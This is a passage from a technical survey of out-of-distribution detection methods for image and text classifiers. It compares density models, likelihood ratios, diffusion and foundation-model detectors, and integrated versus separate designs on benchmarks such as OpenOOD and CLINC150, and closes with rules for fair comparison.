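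Better density models would not remove the difficulty. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out that density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a measurement x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.1 and 0.9 both have a density of 1. If a laboratory records the square of x instead, the density becomes 5 at the first point and about 0.56 at the second. The squared values contain the same information, but the second point now looks nine times less probable than the first.

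### Density as discrimination from noise

The equivalence that Bitterwolf and colleagues proved between density models and binary networks gives another reason for the failure. Let λ be the number of outliers per ID input in the training data, and let r(x) be the ratio of the two densities at x. Dividing the formula for $p(i \mid x)$ through by the outlier density gives

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid i)}{p(x \mid i) + \lambda\, p(x \mid o)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + \lambda}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p(x \mid i)}{p(x \mid o)}$$

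If the outliers are uniform random noise, with every pixel value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their density is 1 everywhere. Then r(x) equals the ID density $p(x \mid i)$. The fraction r/(r + λ) increases with r. With λ = 1, for example, densities of 0.5, 2 and 8 become probabilities of 0.33, 0.67 and 0.89. A perfect density model and a perfect discriminator against noise therefore rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC and FPR95.

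A detector trained to tell photographs from random noise is unlikely to recognise an unfamiliar animal. Almost any photograph is very different from noise, so the task teaches a network little about dogs or trucks. This fits the erratic results of the trained models described earlier. In the same tests, a VAE reached 83% on classrooms and 21% on house numbers.

The result also fits Le Lan and Dinh's objection. Noise that is uniform in x is not uniform in the square of x, so changing how the data are recorded changes which noise the density model implicitly uses as outliers.

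### Likelihood ratios

If uniform noise is a poor comparison, a team can choose a better one. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) arrived at this idea while working with DNA, in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The model's likelihood separated the new classes from the old with an AUROC of only 63%, because it depended heavily on the proportion of letters that were G or C, which varies widely among bacteria but doesn't identify a class.

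They therefore trained a second, "background" model on altered copies of the same fragments, with random letters replaced at a rate of usually 10% to 20%. The changes destroy many of the patterns specific to a class but leave much of the general composition intact. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{main}}(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

The same method works on images, with pixels altered instead of letters. Suppose the ID data are pictures of clothing on a black background and the OOD input is a handwritten digit. Each black pixel contributes −0.1 to the log-likelihood under both models. Each object pixel contributes −3 under the background model. Under the main model, it contributes −2 for a shirt and −3 for a digit.

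| Image | Black pixels | Object pixels | Main model | Background model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 400 | 384 | −808 | −1,192 | 384 |
| Digit | 650 | 134 | −467 | −467 | 0 |

The digit has the higher likelihood only because it has more black pixels, and the subtraction cancels their contribution.

For the cancellation to work, both models must describe the background equally well. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) lists this requirement among the method's drawbacks, along with the need to tune the rate of alterations and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Ren and colleagues tuned these two settings on other OOD data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. *Resultant* (2024) adds that the subtraction widens the average gap between ID and OOD scores only if the background model gives OOD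 inputs a higher likelihood than ID inputs. This condition holds in the example but isn't guaranteed in general.

In the original experiments, the ratio raised AUROC from 9.5% to 93% with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD. On the bacteria it reached 75.5%, compared with 63% for the softmax score and 69.5% for an average over 20 classifiers. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the published code and settings, they got 12.6% on house numbers. The cause isn't clear, but the discrepancy makes the method hard to rely on.

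By the derivation above, a perfect likelihood ratio ranks inputs in the same order as a binary network trained on ID inputs and their altered copies. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) likewise treats several methods as tests against a stand-in for the unknown OOD distribution. The ratio also avoids the problem with the squared measurements, because changing how the data are recorded multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

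The stand-in can even be an ordinary file compressor. The input-complexity method adds the compressed size L(x), in bits, to the log-likelihood:

$$S(x) = \log_2 p(x) + L(x)$$

Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the density model and 5.5 in compressed form, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.6. The scores are the differences, 2.0 and 1.2 bits per dimension, so the photograph now ranks higher. The method needs no second trained model, but it doesn't settle whether density is the right thing to estimate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that density and generative detectors have fundamental limits of their own.

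### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the procedure mixes an image with random noise ε, and the network tries to predict the noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}(x_t) \rVert^2$$

The constant a sets how much of the image remains after noise is added. A detector can use the loss as a score, since a model trained on ID images should predict the noise less accurately on unfamiliar ones. It can also have the model remove the noise, then measure how much the restored image differs from the original. This second method depends on the noise level, because the model can restore almost any image if there is too little noise, and if there is too much it produces a plausible ID image unrelated to the input, even when the input was familiar.

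Some recent methods apply diffusion to features. DOoD, for example, trains a small diffusion model on the features of ID scenes and scores every pixel of a new scene. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods and reports that DOoD's FPR95, with OOD as the positive class, was 8.8% on 60 pictures of strange objects on roads and 36.5% on a benchmark with more varied scenes.

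Another method, RONIN, checks the label an object detector gives to part of an image. If the label is "cow", a diffusion model erases that part and paints a cow in its place. CLIP then compares the original object, the painted cow and the word "cow". An elephant mislabelled as a cow should match the other two poorly. In *SAM3-O2D2*, Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026) tested RONIN on everyday photographs and measured an AUROC of 95% for large objects but 51% for small ones.

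### OpenGAN and the halfway design

OpenGAN's discriminator has its own weights but takes the classifier's features as input. Kong and Ramanan train it against a generator G, which turns random numbers z into fake feature vectors:

$$\max_D \min_G \; \log D(h) + \lambda_o \log\left(1 - D(h')\right) + \lambda_G \log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)$$

In this objective, written for one ID image, one real outlier and one fake, h is the feature vector of the ID image and h′ is that of the real outlier. The discriminator D learns to give high values to ID features and low values to the features of real outliers and fakes. The generator learns to make fakes that D scores highly, so the fakes move closer to the ID features and D has to learn a tighter boundary around them.

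If the generator became perfect, its fakes would be indistinguishable from ID features and D would be useless. Kong and Ramanan therefore save versions of D during training and keep the one that best separates ID images from a validation set of real outliers. A variant called OpenGAN-0 uses real outliers only for this choice, and fakes are the only outliers it trains on.

In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, most of the gain came from switching from pixels to the classifier's features, which raised the binary network's average AUROC on new kinds of outlier from 51% to 89%. Adding the fakes raised it to 98%, and OpenGAN-0 did equally well.

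A harder test used street scenes in which the unknown pixels belonged to things like strollers. After training on real unknown pixels, OpenGAN scored 88.5% and a binary network on the same features scored 86.1%. OpenGAN-0, which trains only on fakes, scored 70.9%, slightly below the softmax score's 72.1%. Fakes seem to be a poor substitute for real outliers when the unknown objects resemble known ones.

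The discriminator takes up 2 MB, compared with 250 MB for the street-scene network, and adding it doesn't change the classifier's predictions. But it receives only the classifier's features. If the classifier maps a stroller to the same features as a motorcycle, the discriminator can't separate them, though a detector with access to the pixels might. The discriminator also can't filter inputs before the classifier runs, and the team has to retrain it whenever the classifier's features change.

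### Foundation models as detectors

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data for many uses. A team with a small task classifier can run a foundation model alongside it as the detector, often without further training.

The simplest method is the nearest-neighbour score, computed from the foundation model's features. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed it with DINOv2 on ImageNet. FPR95 averaged 29% over four common OOD datasets and was 8.9% on two supposed to be harder, ImageNet-O and NINCO. The corresponding figures for SigCLIP, a model similar to CLIP, were 54% and 77% with the best of four scoring methods.

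Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the training. Learning from captions such as "a bird on a branch" does little to make a model represent the details that separate one bird from another, whereas DINOv2 learns from images alone, by filling in hidden parts of them. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four common datasets, so a team using it as a detector should first try it unchanged.

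CLIP can use class names instead of stored images. It converts the image and each name to vectors, and the score depends on how close the image's vector is to the nearest name's vector. CLIP's image features also work with most of the post-hoc scores. The best choice again depends on the data. In figures that Görnhardt and colleagues collected for objects cut out of larger pictures, the energy score had an AUROC of 90% with everyday photographs as ID and 74% with driving scenes as ID. The Mahalanobis score had 83% and 91%, and a score based on class names had 83% and 56%.

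Görnhardt and colleagues' own method uses SAM 3, which finds all instances of a named thing in an image. It works in four steps:

1. An object detector draws boxes around objects and labels them, for example "cow".
2. SAM 3 receives the word "cow" and looks for cows in the whole image.
3. The method compares the two sets of boxes. Two boxes match if their shared area is at least 20% of the area they cover together.
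4. The score is SAM 3's highest confidence among the matching boxes. An object without a match counts as OOD.

With everyday photographs as ID, the SAM 3 method had an AUROC of 97.5% and an FPR95 (counting ID as positive) of 6.6% on objects from MS-COCO, another photograph collection. RONIN had an AUROC of 92.3% and an FPR95 of 25.4%. No picture in this test contained both known and unknown objects. When pictures could contain both, as pictures of a real street would, the SAM 3 method's FPR95 rose to 16% and RONIN's to 51%.

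SAM 3 also does worse on small objects, with an FPR95 of 22% against 4% for large ones. Some of its mistakes come from the class names, such as accepting a pineapple as a "potted plant" and failing to confirm an armchair as a "chair". The method would probably have more trouble with classes whose names rarely appear in ordinary text, such as plankton species or tumour grades.

At the threshold that rejected 5% of detections on in-distribution images, about 95% of the rejected detections were mistakes by the object detector, such as a wrong label or a box around nothing. The benchmark counts these rejections as false alarms, but most operators would want such mistakes rejected.

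Strong pretrained features don't guarantee good detection. Nayal and colleagues grouped the features of InternImage, a large pretrained network fine-tuned to label every pixel, and flagged groups with low logits. This is a post-hoc score, not a separate detector. Its FPR95 (counting OOD as positive) was 62% on the road pictures and 69% on the more varied scenes. A nearest-neighbour method in the same comparison had 10% and 39%, so the problem was probably how the score used the features.

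### Were the unknown classes in the pretraining data?

The foundation model's training data may include classes that are unknown to the classifier. For example, ImageNet-O's images come from ImageNet-22k, the larger version of ImageNet, which was also part of DINOv2's training data. DINOv2 had therefore probably trained on many of the images that the test treats as unknown, which may partly explain its surprisingly good result there. Although it trained without class labels, it could still learn to place similar objects together and away from the known classes. The null space experiment had a similar flaw.

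The SAM 3 results raise the same question. Elephants and pineapples are common in photographs and captions, and a model that has learned to recognize elephants can more easily reject the label "cow" for one. Görnhardt and colleagues did not test objects missing from SAM 3's training data.

A foundation model's familiarity with everyday objects is a real advantage if most of the unknown inputs in deployment will be such objects. If they will be new products, rare diseases or unusual sensor faults, the benchmark results are probably too optimistic. A fairer test would use private images, or images of things that did not exist when the model's makers collected their training data.

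### What a team gains by keeping the detector separate

For a classifier already in use, the main advantage of a separate detector is that the team doesn't have to retrain the classifier or repeat its accuracy tests. The team still has to test the two together, because the detector determines which predictions reach the user. For example, a new detector could reject half the scans from one older machine, even though the medical classifier is as accurate as before.

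The team can also update the detector without changing the classifier. If a new kind of stray fibre appears in plankton images, the team can add examples to the outlier data, retrain the detector and set a new threshold. It can then compare the old and new detectors on the same recorded images before switching. With an integrated detector, the same update could change how the classifier labels copepods.

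Replacing the classifier can be just as easy. Görnhardt and colleagues point out that several earlier methods need the full ID training data and retraining for every new object detector, while SAM 3 needs neither.

Adding a class is harder, since both models have to change. A binary network, an autoencoder or a density model has to be retrained with images of the new class. A nearest-neighbour detector needs only the features of those images, and SAM 3 needs only the name of the class. If the team updates only the classifier, the detector will keep rejecting images of the new class.

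Like the shared discriminator, a separate detector can learn from ID inputs without class labels, which are usually much easier to collect than labeled ones. There is some evidence that this helps, though it comes from a discriminator that shared a classifier's network. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that when only 10% of the ID images had class labels, a discriminator trained on all the images alongside the classifier worked better than outlier exposure.

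Unlabelled images from everyday use may contain inputs that the detector should reject. If 1% of a laboratory's unlabelled plankton images show jellyfish, which are not a known class, and none of its outlier images do, an ideal binary network would learn that jellyfish are certainly in-distribution and accept them all. Someone still has to check the unlabelled images, or at least a good sample of them, before training the detector on them.

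## Comparing how well the designs detect

Comparisons between detectors usually change several things at once, such as the network, outlier data, tuning and test images, so a difference in AUROC can come from any of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues came close to changing only the design in one experiment, but it covered only small images and detectors trained with outliers.

### Joint and separate training under equal conditions

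They trained one network to classify ID images and a second, binary network to tell ID images from OpenImages photographs. They then trained a single network, the shared discriminator described earlier, to do both jobs. All the networks had the same architecture and 100-epoch training schedule, and the detectors trained on the same outliers.

With CIFAR-10 as ID, the OOD test images were house numbers, classrooms, two kinds of artificial noise, CIFAR-100, Tiny Images and celebrities' faces. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the researchers used CIFAR-10 in its place and left out the faces, because CIFAR-100 has classes for men and women. The table shows the mean FPR95, with ID as the positive class. The combined score, $s_3$, uses both the discriminator and the classifier's confidence.

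| ID data and score | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, discriminator alone | 23.49% | 19.56% |
| CIFAR-10, combined with the classifier | 21.40% | 16.06% |
| CIFAR-100, discriminator alone | 32.50% | 31.86% |
| CIFAR-100, combined with the classifier | 41.94% | 33.06% |

Joint training did better in every row, but a few test sets account for most of the difference. In the second row, the separate pair accepted 27% of the faces and the jointly trained network accepted 2%. Without the faces, the averages would be 20.5% and 18.4%. In the last row, the whole gap comes from house numbers and smooth noise. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the near-OOD test for a CIFAR-100 classifier, the separate pair was slightly better, at 81.2% against 82.7%. The published figures don't include a range across training runs, so the small gap in the third row could easily be due to chance.

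Bitterwolf and colleagues also paired the jointly trained discriminator with the ordinary classifier, which had been trained separately. The mean FPR95 was 15.96% on CIFAR-10 and 33.38% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as for the fully shared network. The discriminator apparently learns better features when its network also learns the classes, and it keeps that advantage whichever classifier it is paired with.

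A team that can't change its existing classifier could train a second network on both classification and detection, ignore its class predictions, and run its discriminator beside the old classifier. The second network would be a separate detector because it has its own weights, but based on these results it should detect about as well as an integrated one.

On near-OOD images, the ordinary classifier's confidence beat both discriminators:

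| ID data | Near-OOD test | Classifier's confidence | Separate discriminator | Jointly trained discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 83.8% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 96.5% | 95.3% |

A detector that guessed at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the discriminators in the bottom row were useless. Unlike a binary network, a classifier has to learn the details that distinguish a wolf from a fox, and its confidence tends to fall when an input's details don't match any of its classes.

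Adding the classifier's confidence to the discriminator fixes most of this but can make detection worse in other cases. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the separate discriminator accepted 14% of house numbers on its own and 69% when combined with the separately trained classifier. That classifier was often unsure about in-distribution images, so the combined threshold had to be low enough to accept them, which also let in many house numbers.

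Training on outliers mattered much more than the choice of integrated design. Over five combinations of ID and outlier data, the mean FPR95 was 61% for the ordinary classifier and between 18% and 20% for outlier exposure, the background class and the shared discriminator. Nearly all of that improvement was on far-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, every detector trained on OpenImages outliers did worse than the ordinary classifier's softmax score.

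### Integrated detectors and post-hoc scores on OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5 is the broadest comparison of integrated detectors with post-hoc scores. Zhang and colleagues tested 40 methods on four in-distribution datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (the full 1,000 classes), and ImageNet-200 (a subset of 200 of those classes). They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, three times per method on each dataset except ImageNet-1K, where they used the larger ResNet-50 and a single run.

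Zhang and colleagues also gave all methods that train on outliers the same outlier data within each benchmark. These outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes when CIFAR is the in-distribution data, and from the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes when ImageNet-200 is. None of these classes appears in the test sets. For ImageNet-1K, they could not easily find training outliers that didn't overlap with the test images, so they left those methods out.

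The table shows AUROC, averaged over the test sets in each group.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Post-hoc** | | | | |
| Maximum softmax | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
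| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| **Integrated** | | | | |
| Confidence branch | 89.84% | 92.85% | 70.66% | 83.94% |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.12% | 95.51% | 70.77% | 85.51% |
| Logit normalisation | 92.33% | 96.74% | 74.62% | 91.54% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82% | 96.00% | not tested | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, the trained methods outperform the post-hoc ones. Nearest neighbours is the best post-hoc score on near-OOD images, and logit normalisation beats it by 1.7 points without using any outliers. Rotation prediction does slightly better, at 92.68%, and outlier exposure beats nearest neighbours by more than four points.

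On ImageNet-1K the order reverses. ASH on an ordinary classifier beats every trained method in the benchmark, including rotation prediction, which scores 76.52% on near-OOD images and 90.00% on far-OOD images. Logit normalisation scores lower than plain softmax on near-OOD images. ASH is not a safe default either, because it scores about 13 points lower than softmax on CIFAR-10.

Differences in the amount of training may explain part of the reversal. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained networks for 100 epochs by default, though some methods followed their own official settings. On ImageNet-1K, they used published weights where they could and otherwise fine-tuned a finished classifier for 30 epochs at a low learning rate. Thirty epochs may be too few to rearrange the features of a network that has already learned 1,000 classes. They also suggest that these methods may need larger models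 or longer training on big datasets. So the ImageNet result is good evidence against briefly retraining a finished classifier, but weaker evidence against training for detection from the start.

ASH may also have had an advantage on this network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 21 post-hoc scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different training recipes. The kind of OOD input explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of score and recipe explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. ASH and ReAct were at or near their best on the standard recipe, which OpenOOD uses and which researchers usually use to develop scores.

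SCALE, a relative of ASH that rescales activations, had the best average performance in the study. GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at several layers, came second and performed well across recipes. In OpenOOD, however, GRAM reached only 61.70% on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, about 14 points below softmax. A score's rank depends heavily on how many easy test sets go into the average. The study's average also includes handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images, which may explain part of the disagreement with OpenOOD.

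### When outlier exposure keeps its lead

Outlier exposure's four-point lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks or disappears elsewhere. On ImageNet-200, it scored 84.84% on near-OOD images, 1.5 points above softmax, but its 89.02% on far-OOD images was below both softmax (90.13%) and ASH (93.90%).

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure scored 88.30% on near-OOD images, about seven points above the maximum logit. One of the two near-OOD test sets is Tiny ImageNet, and the training outliers are also ImageNet photographs, though from other classes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to this similarity. An average of 88.3% could come from nearly 100% on Tiny ImageNet and about 77% on the other test set, CIFAR-10, so it doesn't establish that the network got better at rejecting unfamiliar objects in general. On far-OOD images, outlier exposure scored slightly below nearest neighbours, which needs no outliers.

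Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, reached the same explanation using a different benchmark. Outlier exposure was almost perfect on the usual CIFAR-10 tests but did poorly on a large ImageNet benchmark, where the maximum logit still did well. They measured distances between features and found that the training outliers overlapped with the test outliers in the small tests. For a dataset as varied as ImageNet, they found it hard to choose training outliers that represent everything the classifier might receive.

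An operator should therefore check how closely the available outliers resemble the inputs the system will have to reject in use. A clinic with records of rare diseases may face conditions as favourable as those in the CIFAR-100 test, while a phone app that identifies whatever people photograph probably faces conditions closer to those in the ImageNet test.

### What OpenOOD leaves out

OpenOOD contains little evidence about separate detectors. Zhang and colleagues excluded generative ones, saying that none had yet worked at the scale of ImageNet. The closest method tested is OpenGAN, which works on the classifier's features. It scored 53.71% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, barely better than chance, and its far-OOD result had a standard deviation of more than 15 points across three runs.

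This is far below the 98% that Kong and Ramanan reported on Tiny ImageNet. OpenGAN uses outliers to choose which version of the discriminator to keep, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods whose settings were originally chosen using test samples. In OpenOOD, the outliers used for this choice come from classes that don't appear in the test. This stricter selection may not explain the whole difference, because the ID datasets and networks also differ. Regardless of the cause, a method whose results vary this much between runs would be hard to rely on.

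The ID images in the standard tests also look like the training images. OpenOOD has a second, "full-spectrum" test that adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes and counts them as ID. On ImageNet-1K, the softmax score's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.02% in the standard test to 60.79% in this one, and most other methods lost more than ten points. A detector with good standard results may therefore reject many blurry or unusual pictures of the known classes.

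### Newer results on the same benchmark

The public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has no announcements after its launch in June 2023. More recent results come from individual papers that use the same test sets.

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) improves outlier exposure by changing its targets. Ordinary outlier exposure trains a network to give a school bus equal probabilities of being a truck, a cat or a dog. AOE instead softens the network's own prediction by dividing the logits by a learned temperature, and uses the result as the target. If the logits for the bus are 3 for truck and 0 for cat and dog, the network gives truck a probability of 91%. At a temperature of 3, the target becomes 58% for truck and 21% each for cat and dog. Training on this target makes the network less confident, but it can still rate the bus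 as more like a truck than a cat or dog.

On CIFAR-10, this lowered FPR95 by about 2.4 points on near-OOD images and 2.5 on far-OOD images, compared with ordinary outlier exposure. On ImageNet-200, the reductions were 2.0 and 2.1 points. The largest reduction was 9.1 points, on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, but the reduction on near-OOD images was only 0.6. Both methods train on outliers, so these figures don't show whether doing so beats a post-hoc score.

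*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) instead uses CLIP to compare each image with text descriptions. With ImageNet-1K as ID, the method's AUROC was 96.74% on textures and 84.16% on NINCO, one of the two near-OOD test sets. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it separated handwritten digits perfectly and reached 91.81% on CIFAR-100. Its far-OOD results on the CIFAR datasets beat those of the methods trained for detection.

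But CLIP is a larger network with far more training data than a ResNet-18 that learned from 50,000 small pictures, so the comparison reflects the pretraining more than the design. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining alone by comparing two transformers of the same size, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other pretrained as DINOv2 with a linear classifier on top. With the same simple scores, the DINOv2 version detected better in every case.

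Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can have very different false-positive rates at a given threshold. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports both AUROC and FPR95 for post-hoc methods on ImageNet-1K. On far-OOD images, ODIN had an AUROC of 89.47%, and OpenMax, which estimates an extra "unknown" probability from a finished classifier, had 89.26%. But ODIN's FPR95 was 43.96%, while OpenMax's was 34.31%.

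### Changing only the training loss

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, asked whether a different general-purpose loss would make a classifier better at detection. They trained ResNet-18 five times with each of four losses on OpenOOD's data, without outliers:

- Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, the negative log of the correct class's probability.
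- Prototype loss pulls each image's features towards a learned point for its class, much as isotropy maximisation does.
- Triplet loss takes an image, another of the same class and one of a different class, and trains the network to place the first two closer together.
- Average precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all other images by their score for that class.

The table shows near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, in that order.

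| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23% / 90.98% | 80.94% / 80.46% | 83.54% / 91.16% |
| Prototype | 87.87% / 91.28% | 79.95% / 79.85% | 80.78% / 89.73% |
| Triplet | 88.85% / 92.25% | 76.95% / 80.50% | 74.44% / 84.70% |
| Average precision | 88.80% / 92.34% | 79.32% / 77.68% | 82.47% / 90.54% |

Triplet loss and average precision loss have a small advantage on CIFAR-10, but this advantage disappears as the number of classes grows. Triplet loss does especially badly on ImageNet-200, where it scores nine points below cross-entropy on near-OOD images. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to form when there are many varied classes. They recommend cross-entropy as the default.

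The study doesn't completely isolate the effect of the loss, because each network used a score suited to its outputs. The triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image, and the others used the softmax probabilities or their entropy. But nearest neighbours also works on an ordinary classifier. In OpenOOD, it reached 90.64% and 92.96% on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network trained by cross-entropy, which is better than the results for any of the four losses in the study. Changing the score on the standard network therefore improved detection more than changing the loss did, and it needed no retraining.

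### Detectors that learn to recognise a dataset

The comparisons above mostly involve scores with at most a few settings. A detector can also fit many weights to OOD examples, for example to combine several scores or to find the most useful direction in feature space. Researchers usually test such a detector on new images from the same OOD dataset they used to fit it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared this with a stricter test, in which they fitted the detector on some OOD datasets and tested it on a different one.

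The experiments used 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The baseline compares an input's distance to the nearest class mean with how much its distances to all the class means vary, and it requires no fitting. The table shows average AUROC.

| ID data and detector | Same OOD dataset in fitting and testing | New OOD dataset in testing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nothing fitted | 89.13% | 89.13% |
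| ImageNet, 13 summary values combined | 92.09% | 90.15% |
| ImageNet, linear rule on all features | 98.91% | 91.65% |
| CIFAR-100, nothing fitted | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 summary values combined | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| CIFAR-100, linear rule on all features | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On CIFAR-100, the linear rule is almost 14 points better than the baseline in the usual test but six points worse in the strict one, because it has mostly learned what particular datasets look like. The binary networks that Kong and Ramanan trained on raw pixels had a more severe version of the same problem.

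Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's validation outliers caused no such inflation, so the usual way of choosing a setting for one score seems safe. The risk grows with the number of directions in feature space that the detector can use. Adding parameters while keeping the same 13 inputs raised the result in the usual test but barely changed the result in the strict one.

Lee and Kang studied detectors on classifiers that were already trained, but the same test would work for any design that trains on outliers. A plankton laboratory whose outliers are fibres, bubbles and jellyfish could train three detectors, leaving a different kind of outlier out of each one's training data, and test each detector on the kind left out.

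### Out-of-scope requests in text

CLINC150 is a useful test for data other than images because Larson and colleagues (2019) tried all three designs on it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. They collected short requests to a digital assistant, such as moving money between accounts or asking how long rice keeps. The dataset has 22,500 requests covering 150 known intents and 1,200 that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

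The same crowdsourcing produced the in-scope and out-of-scope requests, so they resemble each other in style and often in topic. The out-of-scope requests were hard to collect. When workers answered prompts meant to produce them, only about 69% of their answers were out of scope.

The researchers tested a threshold on the classifier's top probability, an extra class for out-of-scope requests, and a separate binary classifier that filtered requests first. The table shows the results for BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned for the task.

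| Design | Out-of-scope training examples | Known intents named correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Separate classifier, reduced in-scope data | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate classifier, Wikipedia sentences added | 250, plus 14,750 sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

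(The threshold needed no outliers for training, but its value came from a validation set with 100 of them.)

The extra class detects best when it has 250 outliers, the same number the separate classifier had, but does worse than both alternatives when it has 100. Of the seven classifiers in the study, though, only four caught more out-of-scope requests with an extra class and 250 outliers. The other three caught more with the better of the two separate classifiers.

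The extra class was also at a disadvantage because the system rejects a request only if "out of scope" gets a higher probability than every intent, and the training data had only 100 outliers and 15,000 ordinary requests. Suppose a request is 50 times as common among out-of-scope requests as among ordinary ones. By the formula for $p(i \mid x)$, an ideal network would still give the extra class a probability of only 25%. If a single intent got most of the other 75%, the system would accept the request.

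A lower threshold on the extra class's probability would catch more of these requests but also cause more false alarms. The share caught therefore depends on both how well a design ranks requests and where its threshold is set. The study doesn't separate these two effects, which it could have done by reporting an AUROC for each design.

The Wikipedia sentences helped some of the simpler classifiers but made the separate BERT classifier worse. Encyclopedia sentences are easy to distinguish from requests to an assistant by style alone, so the BERT classifier may have learned little from thousands of them about which requests the assistant can handle. The best result in the study came from Rasa, a toolkit for building assistants, which caught 66% of the out-of-scope requests when trained with an extra class and 250 outliers.

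### Rules for a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires both designs to use the same backbone, meaning the same architecture and pretraining. If a team tests a detector built on DINOv2 against the softmax score of an old ResNet, it should also test a linear classifier on DINOv2 with its own post-hoc score. Otherwise it could end up running two networks when replacing the ResNet would have worked better.

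Every design should also have access to the same outliers. If the team has 250 examples, it should use all 250 for each option, whether that means training a background class, training a separate network, or tuning a post-hoc score. The team should keep at least one whole source of OOD inputs out of training and tuning. It should average near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, because a design can gain 40 points on noise and house numbers while getting worse on unfamiliar animals.

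Unequal tuning can bias a comparison and is easy to overlook. A researcher who tries 50 settings of a new method but only one of an old method gives the new method 50 chances to look good. The simplest remedy is to give each design the same number of trials and use the same validation data to choose the best setting for each. Each trial of an integrated detector requires training a network, so equal computing time may be a fairer limit than an equal number of trials.

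Each design needs several training runs because many published gains are small. In OpenOOD, the standard deviation between runs on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 was about 0.2 points for nearest neighbours and outlier exposure, but 1.9 for ODIN and 2.4 for the Mahalanobis score. With three runs per design, two averages have to differ by about 0.7 points to be statistically distinguishable at the usual 5% level if the standard deviation is 0.3, and by about 4.5 points if it is 2.

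Finally, the team should apply post-hoc scores to the integrated model too. Zhang and colleagues' results for AugMix, the augmentation method, show why. These are near-OOD AUROC figures on ImageNet-1K:

| Training | Softmax score | ASH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.02% | 78.17% |
| With AugMix | 77.49% | 82.16% |

Retraining the network and using ASH instead of softmax together gained six points, more than the sum of their separate gains, and produced the best near-OOD result in that benchmark. Comparing only a retrained network that uses softmax (77.49%) with an ordinary network that uses ASH (78.17%) would make retraining look like wasted effort.

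The opposite can also happen. RegMixup, which also trains on blends of two images, raised the softmax score's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 from 83.34% to 84.13% but lowered ASH's from 82.38% to 79.38%. If researchers tested only one score, their conclusion about the training method would depend on which score they chose.

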